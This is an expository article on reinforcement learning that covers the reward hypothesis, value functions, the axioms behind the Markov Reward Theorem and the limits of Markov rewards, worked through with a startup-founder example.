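# The Reward Hypothesis, Policies and Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning

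## Background: rewards, policies and value functions

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a decision maker, called the agent, learns what to do by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, called the environment, and receives a number called the reward. It is not shown the right action, so it has to discover which actions bring a large total reward over time. This is hard because an action can change much later rewards as well as the next one.

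The mathematics grew out of operations research and optimal control in the 1950s and 1960s, and several disciplines now use it with different terms. Sutton (2022) notes in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* that control engineers call the agent a controller and the environment a plant, while psychologists write of an organism, its stimuli and its responses. Reward is also called payoff, gain, utility or, with the sign reversed, cost.

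### The loop of action and reward

The interaction runs in steps. At step t the agent is in a situation, or state, Sₜ, and picks an action Aₜ. The environment then produces a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁, and the agent picks again. The result is one long sequence:

S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

A step can be a tenth of a second for a robot or several months for a company. The standard formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a table of probabilities:

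p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a}

Here p is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that still matters for the future. A single photograph of a ball in flight is not enough, because it does not show the ball's speed. Adding the previous photograph largely fixes this. The reward in such a process is called a Markov reward because it depends only on the latest step.

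Sutton places the source of the reward in the world, outside the agent's direct control. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes one agent that computes its own reward by comparing its state with an internal goal. The formulas are the same either way. Whoever sets the problem decides what the reward should measure. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what the reward function of a general agent would be. Sutton replied that it is arbitrary: in chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it may involve nuts. A goal can be described more simply as a state that the agent should reach. Sutton considers this less general, since a target state cannot express the goal of keeping something going, or how much risk is worth taking to arrive sooner.

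### The founder example

In the same interview, Patel raised the case of a startup founder, who may wait ten years for a single payout. A small Markov decision process can model this, with the company in one of two states, Early or Traction, until it ends in Success or Failure.

| Situation | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Steady | Traction 0.5, Early again 0.4, Failure 0.1 |
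| Early | Gamble | Traction 0.6, Failure 0.4 |
| Traction | (no choice) | Success 0.5, back to Early 0.2, Failure 0.3 |

The reward is 1 on the step into Success and 0 on every other step. In the notation above, p(Traction, 0 | Early, Steady) = 0.5. The probabilities are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not estimates from real companies.

Gamble is more likely than Steady to bring Traction on the next step, but it is four times as likely to bring Failure. Steady often leaves the company where it was, and the founder can then try again. Which action is better therefore depends on the value of another try, which depends on what the founder would do with it.

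Under the Markov assumption, a company that has lost its traction and fallen back to Early has the same odds as a new one. A real founder in that position would have less money left and would perhaps know more about the customers. To represent these differences, one would have to split Early into several situations, for instance by the cash remaining.

In one history that the model can produce, the founder plays Steady and stays in Early, plays Steady again and reaches Traction, falls back to Early, plays Gamble, reaches Traction a second time and then succeeds. Given those actions, this history has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.012.

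### Return, discounting and episodes

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. Each return also contains the next one, since Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, so the easiest way to compute returns is to start at the end and work backwards. For the history above, with γ = 0.9:

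| Step t | Situation | Action | Reward Rₜ₊₁ | Return Gₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early | Steady | 0 | 0.6561 |
| 1 | Early | Steady | 0 | 0.729 |
| 2 | Traction | (none) | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | Early | Gamble | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Traction | (none) | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 1, the return of this history is 1 at every step. A founder who gambles immediately and fails has a return of 0 for any γ.

A discount factor γ below 1 makes earlier rewards count for more. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps of delay and 0.84 after 17, which gives the agent a mild incentive to reach it sooner. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.95 then has an expected lifetime of about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second. The choice of γ also partly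 determines what the agent aims for. For a founder who plans in monthly steps, 0.95 would be a strange choice, because a billion-dollar exit ten years away would be multiplied by 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.002, and count for only about two million dollars today.

An episode is a stretch of experience with a definite end, after which the agent starts afresh. In the founder example, each company is one episode. It starts in Early and ends in Success or Failure, and nothing carries over to the next company. Because every company eventually ends, γ can be 1, and the return is then 1 for a company that succeeds and 0 for one that fails.

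In a continuing task, such as controlling a chemical plant day and night, the interaction never ends and is not divided into episodes. The sum of rewards can then be infinite, as it is when every step gives a reward of 1. Discounting these rewards with γ = 0.9 gives a finite return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The other common remedy is to compare policies by average reward, the long-run reward per step.

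### Policies, values and advantages

A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for each situation. "Always play Steady" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between Steady and Gamble". The founder has a choice only in Early, so the probability of playing Steady there describes the whole policy. Murphy cites a classical result that every finite Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that involves no chance. Finding an optimal policy for the founder therefore requires comparing only "always Steady" with "always Gamble".

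The value function is the return to expect from a situation if the agent follows a given policy from there:

Vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The symbol Eπ stands for the average over all the histories that policy π could produce, each weighted by its probability. In the founder example with γ = 1, the value of a situation is the probability that the company eventually succeeds. This value can differ from the reward for reaching the situation. Arriving at Traction brings a reward of 0, but Traction has a value above 0 because success may follow. Success has a value of 0 because the reward came on the step into it and no further reward follows.

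The action value is the return to expect after taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards:

Qπ(s, a) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Action values let us examine a single departure from a policy, such as one Gamble by a founder who otherwise always plays Steady. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities: Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Qπ(s, a).

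Murphy illustrates the effect of the discount factor on action values with a corridor of five cells. Entering either end cell finishes the episode, and entering the bottom one brings a reward of 1. From the middle cell, an agent can reach the goal in two steps if it moves down first, or in four if it moves up first and then turns round. If it acts optimally after the first move, both moves have an action value of 0 when γ = 0 and 1 when γ = 1, so the action values don't distinguish the shorter route in either case. When γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up is worth 0.729.

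The advantage is the action value minus the value of the situation:

Advπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than the policy's average in the same situation. Suppose two actions have action values of 0.6 and 0.2, and the policy picks each half the time. The value of the situation is 0.4, and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities, so if a policy always picks the same action, that action has an advantage of 0, however good or bad it is. Only an alternative can then have a positive advantage, which is a sign that the policy could improve.

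To compute exact values from these definitions, an agent needs the table of probabilities and the Bellman equations, which relate the value of each situation to the values of those that can follow it. An agent without the table must estimate the values from experience.

### Sutton's four-part agent

In the interview with Patel, Sutton described an agent with four parts, each of which answers a different question.

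| Part | Question it answers | In the founder example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What should I do in this situation? | Steady or Gamble? |
| Value function | How well is it going? | How likely is success from here? |
| Perception | Where am I now? | Is this still Early, or is it Traction? |
| Transition model | If I do this, what will happen? | Where does Gamble lead, and how often? |

The founder example barely needs perception, because its situations come already labelled. A real founder has sales figures, customer complaints and a bank balance, and must judge from them where the company stands. In Sutton's account, perception keeps a running summary and updates it from the latest observation and action, without going back over the whole history. Programs that play Atari video games often use something cruder, the last four frames of the screen. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton,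 Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out a research programme built around a version of this agent, and describes perception as perhaps the least well understood of the agent's four parts.

An agent needs only perception and a policy to act, and Sutton and colleagues call that pair a minimal agent. The value function is for learning. Its output rises or falls as events unfold, and the agent uses those changes to adjust its policy. The transition model lets the agent plan by imagining the outcomes of an action, evaluating them with the value function and changing its policy without taking the action. Planning is slow, so in the Alberta design it runs in the background while the other parts run at every step.

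Patel pressed Sutton on how an agent could learn all the details of a job from a signal as limited as reward. Sutton answered that most of the learning goes into the transition model, which draws on everything the agent senses, with reward as a small but crucial part. Sutton uses the word "model" only for this part and objects to using it for neural networks in general. According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), a Chinese news report on a July 2026 talk, Sutton wants such a model to hold high-level knowledge rather than simulate low-level physics. The example in the talk was whether a person who takes a certain job will be happy.

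Sutton acknowledges that few actual agents have all four parts in developed form. Murphy's survey of common methods includes Q-learning, which learns only action values, and REINFORCE, which learns only a policy. Advantage actor-critic methods learn both a policy and a value function. Sutton's scheme also does not explicitly include exploration, which means deliberately trying actions whose results are uncertain. This omission matters for a founder who does not know the probabilities in the table and could learn what Gamble does only by choosing it.

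Before reinforcement learning can be applied, someone has to write the goal down as a reward. The reward hypothesis holds that this is possible for every goal. The two main questions are whether the hypothesis is true and how an agent can find the actions that earn the reward, usually without knowing the probabilities of their outcomes.

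## What the reward hypothesis claims and when it holds

Sutton published the reward hypothesis on a web page in 2004. It is one sentence long, and each of its phrases adds a condition.

| Sutton's words | What they mean |
|---|---|
| "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" | The hypothesis covers every goal of a person, an animal or a machine. A single goal that does not fit would refute it. |
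| "can be well thought of as" | An accurate description in terms of reward has to exist. The agent does not have to think about reward. |
| "maximization of the expected value" | Where chance plays a part, the average counts. A 50% chance of a return of 1 is worth as much as a certain 0.5. |
| "of the cumulative sum" | All rewards over time count, so a later gain can make up for an earlier loss. |
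| "of a received scalar signal (reward)" | The reward is one number at each step, and the agent receives it. |

Michael Littman restated the hypothesis in 2017, and Sutton and Andrew Barto included it in the 2018 edition of their standard textbook. Researchers treated it as a working assumption for a long time. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) still knew of no study that directly justified the Markov decision process as a model of rational preferences in general. Most of the existing proofs are a few years old.

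### Why the hypothesis matters

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence in 1998 as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If every goal amounts to maximizing some reward, then a machine that could maximize any reward would be intelligent in McCarthy's sense. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that solving reinforcement learning would then be sufficient for building AI. They add that it might also be necessary, since a system that could achieve every goal would be maximizing reward at least implicitly.

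Sutton's reward hypothesis concerns only whether rewards can express goals. A later paper, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues, 2021), makes a different claim, about what an agent will develop when it pursues a reward. It proposes that maximizing reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study as part of intelligence. A robot that keeps a kitchen as clean as possible, for example, would need perception to tell clean plates from dirty ones and memory to find them again. Someone could accept Sutton's hypothesis and still doubt that an agent would ever learn language from a reward for clean kitchens, or believe that reward is enough for intelligence while holding that some goals can't be expressed as a reward.

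### Two readings that make it trivially true

Suppose that a goal is just a desired way of behaving, in the form of a deterministic policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the hypothesis is then true. The designer gives a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what the chosen policy would do, and −1 otherwise. If the founder should always play Steady, then Steady earns 1 and Gamble earns −1. (When episodes can vary in length, 0 for a match and −1 for a mismatch is safer. With +1 per step, an agent may gain by disobeying once if this makes the episode much longer.)

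A designer who defines a goal as behaviour must already know the right action in every situation, which is usually what the agent is there to find out. Bowling and colleagues therefore object to all such definitions, which leave the agent little to compute except how to carry out the policy.

The other reading starts from a utility, a number u(h) that measures how good a whole history h is. Write h·t for the history h followed by one more step t, and let the reward for that step be the change in utility:

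r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

In the sum of these rewards, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total is the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one, so it ranks histories exactly as u does.

Suppose a founder values success at 1 if the company never gambled and at 0.5 if it did. The step from Traction into Success looks the same either way, but its reward has to be 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Whoever computes the reward must therefore remember whether the company gambled. In general, this takes a complete memory of the history, which no limited agent or designer has.

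A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, so it needs no memory of earlier steps. The question is therefore whether a Markov reward can rank all outcomes correctly.

### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over outcomes, where an outcome is a probability distribution over finite histories of observations and actions. A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means they are equally good.

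Distributions are necessary because a ranking of single histories contains too little information. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that knowing someone prefers x to y and y to z does not settle whether they prefer y to a coin toss between x and z. The answer depends on how much better x is than y, which preferences between lotteries reveal.

The definition does not mention the environment. A founder can prefer success to failure without knowing the probabilities in the table, but those probabilities limit which distributions the founder can bring about. Each policy produces one distribution over histories of length n. Policy π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if, from some length onwards, its distribution is always at least as good. This rule allows the preference to reverse at shorter lengths, and it works for goals with or without a deadline.

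"Well thought of" can now be defined precisely to mean that for every preference relation, some reward ranks all policies in the same order. The total may be discounted, and the discount factor γ(t) can differ at each step t. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a value of 0 separates an episode from whatever follows, and a value of 1 at every step gives an undiscounted total, which also covers average reward.

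### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found the four conditions under which preferences between lotteries are equivalent to maximizing the expected value of some number. Each condition can be illustrated with a founder who can succeed quickly (in two steps), succeed slowly (in four) or fail.

| Axiom | Condition | Example |
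|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both | The founder can compare a quick success with a slow one, even if the verdict is that they are equally good. |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | If quick success is better than slow success and slow success is better than failure, quick success is better than failure. |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 | If quick success is better than slow success, then "heads quick success, tails failure" is better than "heads slow success, tails failure", however the coin is weighted. |
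| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 | Some chance of quick success, with failure otherwise, is exactly as good as a certain slow success. |

Completeness allows indifference between two options but rules out having no opinion about how they compare. Some philosophers hold that values such as justice and mercy cannot be compared, and a person who agrees with them would not have complete preferences.

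Economists long regarded independence as implausible. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin and is hiding the result. If it landed tails, the founder fails either way. If it landed heads, the founder would rather have chosen quick success. So choosing quick success is at least as good as the alternative in both cases.

Continuity lets us assign numerical utilities to histories. Let quick success have a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. If the founder finds guaranteed slow success exactly as good as an 81% chance of quick success and a 19% chance of failure, then slow success has a utility of 0.81. The same procedure gives a utility to any history between the best and the worst.

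By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when such a utility exists and the utility of every lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The utility is unique except for its zero point and unit. The theorem justifies the words "expected value" in Sutton's sentence. It also supplies the utility u for the history-dependent reward above, so anyone who accepts the four axioms has a reward of that kind.

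### From one number per history to one number per step

The four axioms treat each history as a separate object, so they do not restrict how the utility of a long history relates to the utilities of its parts. A Markov reward requires such a relation, and two earlier papers worked out much of it.

Pitis added three axioms to the classical four. The first requires that preferences not depend on what a policy would do in situations that can never arise. The second requires that if one plan is better than another before an action, it is still better after the agent takes that action. The third is a mild form of impatience. Pitis showed that preferences satisfying these axioms can require a discount that varies with the state and action. The discount may exceed 1 for some steps, as long as rewards are still discounted in the long run.

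Pitis's motivating example is a walk along an endless cliff with three parallel paths. The walker can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Staying on the high path forever has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to walks that change level, and all the utilities seem reasonable. Fitting a reward to them with γ = 0.9 and one state per path gives the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs for every fixed γ below 1.

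However, for any preferences that satisfy the seven axioms, Pitis found a model with a fixed γ whose optimal values match the true utilities, so an agent that always acts optimally can use it safely. The errors are in the values of worse alternatives, such as staying on the middle path when the low one is available, and they matter when an agent must choose between two imperfect plans.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result with one extra axiom, memorylessness, which lets one ignore the past when comparing two futures that share it. Each step then needs two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. To obtain a plain sum, in which every multiplier is 1, they needed a stronger axiom called additivity. Roughly, it lets one optimize the undecided parts of a history separately and ignore the parts already fixed.

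Their strongest axiom covers goals for which only the final state matters, given the starting point. Winning at chess or tennis is such a goal because the route to victory is irrelevant, unlike in figure skating, where the performance itself counts. For these goals, the utility of a history is the difference between a number for its last state and a number for its first.

### Temporal γ-Indifference

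Bowling and colleagues replaced these conditions with a single axiom that has the discount built in. One can derive it by starting from the result and working backwards. Write t·h for the history that begins with step t and continues with h. With a Markov reward and a discount for each step, its utility must be

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the same recursion as Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ for returns. Because the utility of a lottery is an average, the equation also holds when a distribution A or B takes the place of h:

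u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

u(t·B) = r(t) + γ(t)u(B)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the reward:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

So when the same step comes before two futures, the difference between them shrinks by the factor γ(t), whichever futures they are. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Now divide both sides by 1 + γ(t). The weights on each side then add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a lottery. Since the two utilities are equal, the lotteries are equally good:

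[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

This is Temporal γ-Indifference, a condition that no longer involves rewards or utilities, only preferences. It requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step t such that the indifference holds for all A and B.

Let t be the step from Early to Traction, with a reward of 0 and γ(t) = 1/2. The weights are then 1/(3/2) = 2/3 and (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. Let A be the step from Traction to Success, with a utility of 1, and B the step from Traction to Failure, with a utility of 0. Then t·A has a utility of 1/2 and t·B a utility of 0.

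- The left-hand lottery has an expected utility of 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.
- The right-hand lottery has an expected utility of 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.

The founder is thus indifferent between a two-thirds chance of delayed success and a one-third chance of immediate success. The delay halves the value of success, so the founder needs twice the chance of it.

When γ(t) = 1, both weights are 1/2, and the agent does not mind which of two equally likely futures it has to wait for, even if one is far better than the other. If γ(t) could be any positive number, the axiom would be equivalent to memorylessness.

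### The Markov Reward Theorem

The main result of Bowling and colleagues is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a utility u, a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that:

- the empty history has a utility of 0;
- u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every step t and history h;
- A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B);
- the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its histories.

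The derivation above proves one direction. The proof of the other starts with the utility from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, sets its zero point at the empty history, and defines r(t) as the utility of the step t on its own. Applying the fifth axiom with A as any history h and B as the empty history then gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), because the term γ(t)u(B) is zero. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

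Applying the recursion repeatedly gives the familiar discounted sum. For three steps it is r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

In practice, engineers often choose γ to make learning easier. In the theorem it is part of the goal, and the preferences determine it. Bowling and colleagues calculate it by comparing a step with the same step taken twice. Since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), it follows that

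γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

If a step is worth 1 on its own and 1.9 when it happens twice, its discount factor γ is 0.9. This formula fails for a step with a reward of 0, which in the founder example is every step except the last. We can still find γ for such a step by putting it before a history that has some value. If success one step later is as good as a 90% chance of success now and a 10% chance of failure, then γ for that step is 0.9. A founder who applies this rate at every step will accept an 81% chance of quick success in place of a certain success two steps later, as in the example for continuity.

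Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs the whole reward from these comparisons. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible pairs of observation and action, so it is practical for the founder's handful of situations. A robot with a camera, however, has far too many possible observations for anyone to state preferences about each one.

The theorem shows which goals a Markov reward can express, not that the hypothesis is true of all goals. The remaining dispute is whether every genuine goal satisfies the axioms. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argue that Markov rewards cannot express some natural goals involving several objectives or risk aversion.

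### When the past matters

The founder who dislikes gambling shows how the fifth axiom can fail. This founder values success at 0.5 after one gamble and also after five. The first gamble halves the value of a later success and further gambles don't change it, so no single γ(t) is right for every gamble. If every gamble halved the value, the axiom would hold, with γ equal to 0.5 for a step with Gamble and 1 for all other steps.

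Recording in the state whether the company has ever gambled solves the problem, because the latest step then contains all the information needed to reward success with 1 or 0.5. Pitis described a general method for finding what to add to the state. Under this method, two histories count as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about everything that could follow.

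*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) develops this idea for tasks with a fixed last step. The method merges two histories that end in the same physical state if every plan is as good after one as after the other, and if this remains true after any further step added to both. Under certain conditions on the preferences, the result is the smallest memory that still allows values to be computed recursively. The method applies, for example, to people whose appetite for risk changes with their wealth or whose enjoyment depends on what they are used to.

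The founder needs to remember only a single yes or no. In worse cases, hardly any histories can be merged, so the memory grows with every step. Pitis notes that there may be infinitely many merged states even when the environment has only a few states. Enlarging the state can therefore make the hypothesis hold in principle, but the resulting reward may be unusable in practice.

### The agent's goals and the designer's goals

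The word "received" in Sutton's sentence leaves open where the reward comes from. Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases. With subjective goals, the preferences belong to the agent, which can compute the reward from its own observations. With objective goals, the preferences belong to a designer, who watches what happens and sends the agent the reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) calls the designer Alice and the learning agent Bob.

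Alice may see more than Bob. Suppose Alice is an investor and Bob is a software agent that runs a company for her. Bob sees a sales dashboard, while Alice also sees the audited accounts. The theorem still applies, with Alice's observations in place of Bob's. Alice multiplies each reward by the discounts up to that point before sending it, so Bob only has to add up the rewards he receives. She can also track whether the company has ever gambled, even if Bob has no memory of it.

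Textbook diagrams usually show the reward coming from the environment together with the next state. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has complained that this puts the reward in the wrong place. He is right about where goals come from, since success in the founder example has a reward of 1 because someone prefers success to failure.

The diagrams have a practical purpose. An agent that could set its own reward at will would have no reason to do anything else, so the reward has to lie outside the agent's direct control, where Sutton places it. The environment in this sense can include parts of the agent's own body or computer, so the reward need not come from the outside world.

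### Inconsistent human preferences

People regularly break these axioms. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people prefer a certain prize of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each, so independence requires the same preference in both.

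Another common inconsistency involves time. Someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but on day 100 take the $100 rather than wait another day. With a Markov reward, adding the same 100-day wait before both options cannot reverse their order.

If human goals are among "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", this looks like a refutation. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. A chess player who blunders still wants to win. Pitis similarly thinks that violations of rationality are unavoidable for limited minds and do not count against the axioms as a standard.

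This reply works well for mistakes. Someone who sees that the two choices about prizes conflict may correct one of them, and a reward can encode the corrected preferences. The reply is weaker when the person understands the conflict and stands by both choices, because the behaviour then reflects no consistent preference that a reward could express. Bowling and colleagues assume that all goals can be stated rationally when they prove that the reward exists, so a critic can reject that assumption without making a mathematical error.

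### What a reward of 7 means

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) ask what it means for a reward to be 7. They borrow the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Abel and Ho treat rewards as form and the preferences they encode as meaning, so a reward of 7 can't be interpreted from the number alone.

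The founder example has a reward of 1 for success. If the reward were 7, every return would be seven times as large and every comparison between policies would come out the same, so the two rewards express the same goal. But adding a reward of 1 to every step, with γ = 1, changes the goal from succeeding to staying in business. A company that succeeds in two steps then has a return of 3, while one that lingers for ten steps and fails has a return of 10. This is why the Markov Reward Theorem fixes the reward's zero point but not its unit.

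Some changes alter many of the rewards without altering the goal. A bonus of 0.2 for reaching Traction might be added to encourage a founder, but on its own it could change the goal. A company that keeps falling back to Early and recovering would collect the bonus repeatedly, and a founder might come to prefer that to finishing. Subtracting 0.2 whenever the company leaves Traction, including when it succeeds, fixes this. Every company ends outside Traction, so with γ = 1 the bonuses and deductions cancel and all policies keep their original order. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to improve on yesterday's time. The runner must dislike getting slower as much as they like getting faster, or the best plan is to alternate between getting slower and getting faster.

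Abel and Ho use the same approach to compare rewards with other ways of writing down a goal. Markov rewards are convenient because an agent can compute values from them one step at a time, but several alternatives can express more. One is temporal logic, whose formulas can specify the order in which events should happen.

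## Goals that a single reward cannot express

Markov rewards cannot express every goal. Abel and colleagues proved this in 2021 using only two states and two actions. In their setup, Alice, the designer, has a task in mind and looks for a reward that will make Bob, the agent, pursue it.

Naming a goal or a best policy often leaves much of the task open. In a grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal as fast as possible" does not settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still forever. Abel and colleagues therefore define a task in one of three ways:

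- **A set of acceptable policies.** Each of them must have a higher value from the start than every policy outside the set.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice may rank some policies as great, some as good and some as bad, and stay neutral about the rest.
- **An ordering of trajectories**, which are histories of a fixed length. Alice may want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

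Each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

### Gambling in exactly one season

Suppose a company's seasons alternate between summer and winter, starting in summer, and the founder chooses Steady or Gamble in each season. Neither action affects which season comes next. The founder wants to gamble in exactly one season and does not mind which.

Let the rewards in summer be a for Steady and b for Gamble, and in winter c for Steady and d for Gamble. A founder who always plays Steady in summer and Gamble in winter collects a, d, a, d and so on. The value of this policy is a + γd + γ²a + γ³d + …, which equals (a + γd)/(1 − γ²). The other values have the same form:

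| Summer | Winter | Acceptable? | Value, times (1 − γ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Gamble | Yes | a + γd |
| Gamble | Steady | Yes | b + γc |
| Steady | Steady | No | a + γc |
| Gamble | Gamble | No | b + γd |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable total would be larger. So no rewards a, b, c and d can express this goal, whatever γ is. Abel and colleagues add that changing how the actions lead from one state to the other does not make the goal expressible either.

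The same problem arises for a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. Whether an action is right in one square depends on what the robot does in the others.

Whether a reward can express a goal can depend on how strictly we read "acceptable". Suppose the founder has a weaker goal, which rules out only the policy of gambling in both seasons. A reward of 1 for Steady and 0 for Gamble puts the three acceptable policies above the fourth, though it ranks "always Steady" highest. To make the three equally good, we would need a = b and c = d, but then the unacceptable policy would be just as good.

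### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. It uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards:

Vπ(s₀) = Σ ρπ(s, a) r(s, a)

Here s₀ is the starting state, and ρπ(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Once the algorithm has computed these counts, each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming then finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the largest margin. If that margin is zero, no reward function meets every requirement.

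The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, because comparing them with all other policies would take too long. This is enough because an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state. A series from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must pass through a neighbour. That neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy, so any policy that beats the neighbour also beats the starting policy.

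The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but only if rewards can be any real numbers. If they must come from a fixed, finite list, the problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Alice must also know which environment Bob will work in, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on small environments, typically with four states and three actions, which allow 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This share is not an estimate of how many human goals a reward can express, since few people would want a randomly drawn set of policies.

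### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied goals that people are more likely to have. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. It is easy to write a reward that only makes the best policy score highest, since a designer who knows that policy can reward each of its actions. But in a large problem, such as training a robot, the agent usually ends up with an imperfect policy, so the reward also has to give the better of two imperfect policies the higher value.

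Suppose a founder spends each quarter on either customers or staff, which earns 1 point for that objective and 0 for the other. With γ = 0.9, the expected returns are:

| Policy | Customers | Staff | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always customers | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always staff | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each quarter | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A founder who judges each policy by the lower of its two values prefers the coin flip. If the two objectives are combined into one reward with weights v and w, the three policies are worth 10v, 10w and 5v + 5w. The last is the average of the other two, so no choice of weights can make it higher than both.

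Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces the order of policies, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's result implies that, apart from degenerate cases, no Markov reward can express several other natural rules. One gives the first objective absolute priority and uses the second only to break ties. Another counts how many objectives reach a target.

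### Risk

Many people would rather have a sure 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this caution with a utility function that rises more slowly as the amount grows, such as the square root. The sure option then has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of ½√11 ≈ 1.66.

A reward can easily express this kind of caution when there is only one payout. The designer sets the reward to √5 or √11 instead of 5 or 11. The founder example has one payout per company, so this method works for a cautious founder.

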